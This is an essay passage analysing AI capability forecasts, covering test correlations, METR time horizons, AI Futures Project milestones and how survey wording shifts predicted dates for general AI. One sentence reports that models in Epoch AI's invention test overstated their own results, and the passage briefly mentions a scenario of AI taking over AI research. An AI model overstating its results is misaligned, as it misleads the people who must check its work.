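| All, as scored | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

On a set of four tests, the share fell further, to 64 percent, among models released after September 2024, when developers began selling models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that the factor was strongest while all the companies were building larger versions of the same kind of model, and weakened once they began to specialize.

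The existence of the factor is well supported. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a share of about 66 percent across 591 models. The fall is much less certain. It comes from comparing seven earlier models with seven later ones, and the 64 percent figure is based on only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven later models, one shuffle in twenty still gave a share of 58 percent or more, so samples of this size are noisy. Models also approached full marks on some of the tests during these years, and scores near the maximum correlate less even if the underlying abilities have not changed.

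Krakauer also finds that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign that models trade one ability for another. But the method itself produces a negative average like this. The five tests have almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining values must then add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the individual correlations may still mean something, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do arithmetic and coding.

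If a single factor did explain everything, each test would have a pass mark on that factor, and every company's models would pass the tests in the same order. That would support the general idea of a ladder, but not OpenAI's or DeepMind's particular order, because correlations don't show which test models pass first. Krakauer's five tests also consist of short problems with answers that are easy to check. None requires a model to work alone for a week or choose a research question, so they hardly cover the upper steps of OpenAI's ladder.

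For abilities nearer to those steps, the correlation leaves plenty of room for reversals. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for as many different ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. The number of sensible, distinct ideas correlated at 0.76 with the models' results on a similar test of general creativity. Even with a correlation that strong, the two tests would rank more than one in five pairs of models in opposite orders if the scores follow bell curves. The stronger models were also less consistent, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others.

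So the milder claim about order still holds. A model that is much better than another at most tests will probably be better at the next one too. The general factor is a reasonable basis for that sort of guess, but it gives forecasters little reason to rule out an ability because an earlier level is incomplete.

### A prediction about agents

*Levels of AGI* contains a prediction about order that we can now check. Alongside the performance levels, it lists six levels of autonomy: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. For each, it gives the level of AI at which people could successfully use a system that way. A consultant, such as a model that summarizes documents on request, is likely to work with Emerging AGI. An agent, meaning "fully autonomous AI", is likely to work only with Exceptional AGI, which outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, or with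 superintelligence. The paper also gives a lower level at which tools, consultants, collaborators and experts are possible, but it gives none for agents.

By 2026 agents were in daily use. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have them write the tests and check the code. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol did the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction in such work.

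Nobody has officially rated these systems on DeepMind's scale, but they do not look like Exceptional AGI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Import AI, the best success rate on it rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Epoch AI also tested AI on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average, by the standards Epoch expects of people. One of its researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks, and the attempt failed on all of them. This is rapid progress, but a system better than 99 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive work would presumably finish more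 than one freelance project in six. If "agent" means a program that people leave to work on its own for long stretches, agents arrived well before the level at which the table places them.

DeepMind's researchers can argue that their prediction has not failed, because the kind of AI it describes has not clearly arrived. In the original paper, they write that their top level of autonomy implies an AI that "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and knows when to consult people. The agents of 2026 may not meet that standard. Developers still check their work, with good reason, since the models in Epoch AI's invention test overstated their own results.

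The defense is fair, but it makes the prediction much less useful. The prediction becomes one about when people can trust agents unsupervised, while a company deciding whether to buy coding agents in 2025 needed to know when they would work. Even the claim about trust is doubtful. A good personal assistant works alone for days and asks when something is unclear, without being in the top 1 percent at most kinds of mental work. An AI might need a wider margin of skill than a person does, because its mistakes are harder to foresee. Or it might need only ordinary skill and a reliable sense of when to ask, which *Levels of AGI* says its upper levels of autonomy may require.

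Agents are third of five levels on OpenAI's ladder and at the top of DeepMind's autonomy table. Someone who read DeepMind's table as a timetable in late 2023 would have told a software company that it could ignore agents until AI outperformed nearly every expert at nearly everything. The table would have made that forecast worse, though the paper attached no dates to its rows.

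## Can the time between levels be predicted?

Even if abilities always arrived in a ladder's order, a forecaster couldn't tell from the order how long each step would take. Suppose a forecaster had used the first gap on OpenAI's ladder to predict the rest. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and o1, which Altman called the beginning of the reasoners, came out 22 months later. At one step every 22 months, agents would have arrived in July 2026 and innovators in May 2028. But Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents had arrived that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. The predicted dates were about a year too late for agents and 20 months too late for innovators. The ladder can fairly be blamed for this error, since the only reason to expect equal gaps was its numbering.

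To predict the time between levels, forecasters can track a quantity that has a unit, measure how fast it is growing, and extend the trend. They still have to decide how large it must get before the next level begins.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this idea to define a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The usual rate is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

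1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
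4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *b* is 1, success reaches 80 percent at a quarter of *h*, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent has a one-hour horizon at 80 percent.

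A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

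METR first estimated that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Growth then seemed to speed up, with a doubling time of around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds about five months on a different set of tasks, though a language model estimated the human times for those tasks.

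Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the estimates

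Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

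The interval was wide for two reasons. First, the best models were solving nearly everything in the test, which left few tasks that could tell them apart. Second, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the lengths of the others were estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. A forecaster can tolerate this kind of error because it shifts the predicted date by a fixed amount, however long the forecast.

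An error in the doubling time does grow, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even on a scale measured in hours, steps that look equal to a forecaster may differ in difficulty. This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, well beyond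 the easy stretch, and the doublings since then have been faster than the earlier average.

A larger problem for forecasting general AI is that the tasks cover a narrow range of work. METR says they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have results that a program can check, and need little background knowledge. A two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knew the project might need far less time. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If one field's horizon is a thousandth of another's and both double every four months, the first field is about ten doublings, or more than three years, behind.

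The November update also included tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model much more easily when a program can check its answers, so judgment may improve more slowly than coding. It may also improve suddenly, and nobody can calculate a doubling time for test design while the models' score is zero.

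### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the forecast takes one line:

*time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)*

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. Going from 8 hours to 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, is a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings. Making the target eight times longer adds three more doublings.

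| Target, starting from 8 hours | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 17 months |
| 1,280 hours | 7.3 | 51 months | 29 months |

The first target is two doublings away from the working week that Faisal reports, taken as 40 hours, and the second is five doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the targets would be reached in about 7 and 18 months.

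The choice of target therefore still matters, but less than on an ordinal scale. If the doubling time is four months, two people who disagree by a factor of eight about the horizon an AI needs will forecast dates a year apart. In the earlier example, renumbering a five-level ladder moved the forecast date for the top level by 33 years. The formula also shows why their dates differ: if they agree on the doubling time, they disagree only about the target.

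No horizon obviously corresponds to general AI. A project that takes a person eight months consists mostly of shorter jobs, and a model that could do each of them, keep good notes and detect its mistakes might not need an eight-month horizon. But a model could also reach that horizon on well-specified programming and still be unable to choose a worthwhile project.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

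The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked hardest at turning such trends into dates for more advanced AI. It is best known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

The group's milestones also form a capability ladder. At the first, Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

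Unlike OpenAI, the group has a model of why one step leads to the next. AI that writes code speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The model estimates how much progress each milestone requires and how quickly that progress will come with AI's help, rather than assuming equal gaps between milestones.

The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. It chose the horizon such a system would need, then estimated how much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as additional computing power, would produce that horizon. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The two inputs that had changed were the horizon's doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4, and the required horizon, which fell from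 three years to one.

The simple formula shows roughly how much each change mattered. The calculation assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 49 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 36 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 30 months |

The total change here is a little over a year and a half, which is close to the change in Kokotajlo's date, though this is not the group's model. About a third of the total came from moving the target. A reader who saw only the new date might think the full change came from faster AI progress.

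### The argument over the model

Critics of the group's forecasts have objected most strongly to the assumption that each doubling will take less time than the last. Even a small acceleration has very large effects. If the first doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. AI would then reach any target, however high, within 40 months, and raising the target from 160 hours to 1,280 would add only 7 months, instead of the 12 it would add without acceleration. The forecast therefore depends very little on the target and almost entirely on the assumed acceleration.

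METR's test favored steady doubling over a faster curve, but it covered only models up to March 2025. A later reanalysis finds that METR's data are compatible with several curves. Forecasters who expect acceleration therefore need a reason beyond these data.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, argues in detail against the model behind *AI 2027*. In the debate that followed, critics said the write-up should have put the assumptions that largely determine the forecast at the front, not in an appendix. They also thought that part of the justification relied on an analogy with humans that might not hold for language models. Defenders replied that forecasts often include intuitive estimates and can still be useful, as in intelligence analysis and prediction markets. One of the model's authors accepted some of titotal's points and promised changes to the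 write-up.

The reply is fair, since nobody can forecast new technology without judgment. But readers need to know which judgment the date depends on, and they can mistake a guess about the shape of a curve for a measurement when they see it charted with a probability distribution.

By August 2026 the group had conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the time-horizon method as serviceable but with "huge weaknesses". They wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponded to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement about acceleration could produce vastly different predictions.

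They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Since an uplift of 1 means no effect, they tracked the uplift minus 1, which doubles when uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 and again when it rises from 2 to 3. This measure is closer to the milestone than a set of programming tasks. But it depends on knowing how much faster programmers have become, and those in the 2025 trial described earlier were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

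### What changed in November 2026

Less than three months later the group moved its dates again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

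Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November all the update's authors expected one in 2027, unless companies slowed down deliberately. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
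| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The third method starts from a ladder whose levels describe how much of a task AI does. The levels are ranked, with no defined distances between them, but the share of tasks at each level is an ordinary number. Forecasters can therefore validly calculate how fast that share is changing and extend the trend without assuming that the steps are equal.

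The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several of them rely on information about Anthropic, and some on the same METR report, so an error in either source would affect more than one row. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that on a logarithmic scale, which turns 2 into about 1.7, the AI-driven part could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its central estimate.

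The group tried different inputs and modelling assumptions to find out why its model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. Its forecasts have also erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. But the speed-up they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario, so whether the world is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* depends on which quantity is measured.

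### A single index of capability

Much of the evidence for faster progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number and so can keep rising after models have mastered any particular test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

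Readers have fitted other lines to the same points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, progress is still faster, but part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain. A forecaster who included the jump in the slope would expect it to recur every year.

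Equal gains on an index may also be unequal gains in what forecasters want to predict, much as Fithian found for task length. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point has recently been adding more to research speed than the one before. A high score also may not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organization sets for its employees.

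Evidence about one gap may also be of little use in predicting the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second step requires the feedback to remain strong while the supply of computing power stays fixed. A doubling of speed so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra labor nearly useless, but such a shortage could still become serious later. Shortening every remaining gap by the same percentage would therefore understate the differences between the milestones.

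### Were ladders to blame for the errors?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores about 18 months of forecasts and is the best recent record of their errors. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best track record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as their predictions for the next six months mostly came true within six to 18 months.

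| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
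| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Each of these questions was about a number that anyone could look up later, not about when AI would reach a level, and forecasters still expected too little. Vague stages can't explain an error about revenue. There may be good reasons to replace ladders with continuous measures, but this record gives no reason to expect accurate forecasts as a result.

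Todd says the forecasts were too slow because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made a similar choice in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. That implies 2.3 doublings, each taking a little over five months. Doubling every four months would instead give three doublings and a horizon of 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too low.

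Todd's other reason is closer to the mistake people make with ladders. Test scores tend to grow exponentially at first, so a rise from 2 percent to 4 represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Todd had not fully appreciated this and had thought of the rise from 2 to 4 as more like one from 10 to 12, treating equal differences in percentage points as equal progress. Drawing a straight line through a ladder's level numbers is a similar error, although Todd's numbers came from a test.

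Forecasts for 2025 were closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, looked fairly close when Epoch AI wrote its review, but a later correction put the result at 72.6 percent against a forecast of 60. These forecasts were also too low, but by less than the ones Todd describes for 2026. Errors would grow in this way if the main difficulty was an acceleration whose effects build up over time.

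Mathematics is the one case in Todd's review where a belief about stages may have made a forecast worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because of a belief that there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. OpenAI's ladder encourages the same belief by placing innovators two steps above reasoners. But Todd does not mention a ladder, and mathematicians distinguished exercises from research long before AI ladders existed, so Todd could easily have made the mistake without one.

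## How much does the forecast depend on the wording of the last level?

Todd's questions had numerical answers that anyone could check, whereas people who forecast general AI often have different events in mind. Researchers could best measure how much this changes the forecast dates by giving similar people the same evidence and varying only the description of the event. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, has come fairly close to this.

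### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 forecast when machines could do so for every *occupation*. Both versions of the question included instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

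The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The people who answered the two versions were comparable. According to Grace's *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. The gap also appeared in earlier rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 352 researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

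| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Other differences were much smaller. In 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

The exact size of the gap depends partly on how AI Impacts combined the answers. It fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gives some weight to people who named very distant dates. But the gap is also large in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who named the year themselves, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who instead gave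 a probability for a fixed date, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations.

### What else differed between the questions

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" may not have caused the whole gap. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents considered physical work only if the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite instructions not to.

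The occupations version also took people through several steps. Before they gave a date for the endpoint, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. These questions made people think about intermediate stages before the final one, although nobody had ranked the jobs to form a ladder. If the questions pushed the date back, that suggests stages can change a forecast by decades. They might even improve the forecast, since someone who has just thought about surgery may notice obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. AI Impacts varied the steps and the wording together, so its results can't show which of them mattered.

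Neither date can be checked yet, but the later one looks less accurate so far. Respondents to the same survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than three years later. If the researchers also overestimated how long AI would need for other kinds of work, the occupations version made their error larger.

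The dates for the last level were also less stable than those for specific tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date when AI could do every task moved earlier by 13 years and the date when it could do every occupation by 48. Some of this is unsurprising, because distant dates have more room to move. But a reader who followed only the last level would have thought that researchers had changed their minds about AI far more than their answers about specific tasks suggest.

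Most readers have probably seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing a single forecast that combines the two questions, which has a median of 2073. This would make it harder for people to pick the date they prefer, but if respondents understood the two questions as different events, 2073 would not be a forecast for either event.

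These results are mainly of historical interest because respondents answered before reasoning models or useful agents existed. Grace wrote in 2025 that AI Impacts had run another round in 2024 and that results were coming soon.

### A newer panel and a softer target

A more recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

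This target is easier than "every task" because it leaves out physical work and the hardest tenth of each job. But "90 percent" means different things in different surveys. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the target was more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, and machines had to beat only the median person paid to do each one.

The institute asked for the chance that most of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. It did not ask directly when such a system would exist. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

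A headline that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out the 20 percent chance they give to no agreement before 2100. Their forecast for 2050 is conditional on agreement happening before 2100, and it rises from 50 percent in 2050 to 75 percent in 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens around 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right.

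The target is also unclear because a footnote in the institute's report defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could outperform nine in ten professionals and still fall some way short of that.

### Two questions on a forecasting platform

Metaculus, a platform where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The question about the weaker kind is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Both questions ask when someone will develop, test and publicly announce such a system.

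| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The stronger question requires one unified system to meet four criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* says the system must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test that includes text, images and audio, and in which judges try hard to expose it. With suitable robotic equipment, it must also be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average at least 90 percent on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Finally, according to an older summary on Longterm Wiki, it must solve at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

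Both questions were still open in 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted that any single system met all the criteria of either one. The written tests are probably no longer much of an obstacle, since models now solve research problems in physics and finish programming tasks that take people days. The Turing test requires someone to organize a trial that Metaculus's administrators consider well designed, and assembling the model car requires good robotics. The forecast for "general AI" may therefore depend largely on how soon a robot can follow assembly instructions, a skill that DeepMind's definition of AGI does not require.

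Sarma and colleagues thought that concrete tests probably make platforms' dates earlier, but a test that nobody has a reason to pass can make them later. The weaker question is an example. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, its median was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. By mid-2026 the median was September 2027, although AI had meanwhile improved faster than most people expected. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date because the criteria require a single unified system that can play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little reason to build a general-purpose model that is good at this game.

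Metaculus also asks how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence. The median in mid-2026 was 28 months, which would put superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the stronger question's date for general AI. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But in a ladder built from these forecasts, superintelligence would arrive before the level below it, probably because that level requires a robot.

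Forecasts can also differ when the wording is the same. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small betting market that uses the same criteria as Metaculus's stronger question, but its expected year was 2036, compared with Metaculus's 2030. Part of the difference arises because Manifold's figure is an average, which a few very late dates can pull upward, while Metaculus's is a median. Still, the six-year gap is larger than the three years between Metaculus's two questions, so wording is not always the main reason that published dates disagree.

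### Legg and Hassabis

Two of DeepMind's founders made forecasts in the fall of 2026 that seem to conflict. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, which means between October 2028 and October 2029.

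Legg and Hassabis have different targets, though. Legg's "minimal AGI" is roughly an AI that can do the mental work people can typically do. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Very few people could pass that test, so a system could easily meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

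The dates are only ten to 22 months apart, counting from the end of 2027. If Legg expects the full range of abilities to take a year or two longer than the typical ones, the two forecasters agree. If he expects it to take about three years longer, similar to the gap between Metaculus's questions, Hassabis expects the full range sooner than Legg does. Neither published forecast covers the other's target, so we can't tell whether they disagree, but the difference in targets could explain all of the apparent disagreement.

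Using the same number can hide a disagreement in the same way. Kanchwala notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said "two to three years", but he said it in January 2025 and was talking about AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Amodei's window therefore ends in January 2028, before Hassabis's begins.

A forecaster's successive dates for the same target are easier to interpret. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis gave a window of three to five years. If the definition has stayed the same, his newer forecast means he changed his mind, although Kanchwala says that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

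Public expectations also depend on whether the question is about an exceptional achievement or broad competence. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current job by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91 percent and just over half.

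Some of this gap arises because many jobs involve physical work, and people may also think their own job is unusually hard to automate. But the answers suggest that most people don't expect AI to master everyday work before it does anything brilliant. A public survey about "human-level AI" could therefore get very different dates depending on whether respondents were thinking of everyday work or brilliant achievements.

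### Experiments on the form of the question

The forecast also depends on the form of the answer. AI Impacts randomly varied this while keeping the event the same. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and named a year for each. The others received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the wait for a 50 percent chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate.

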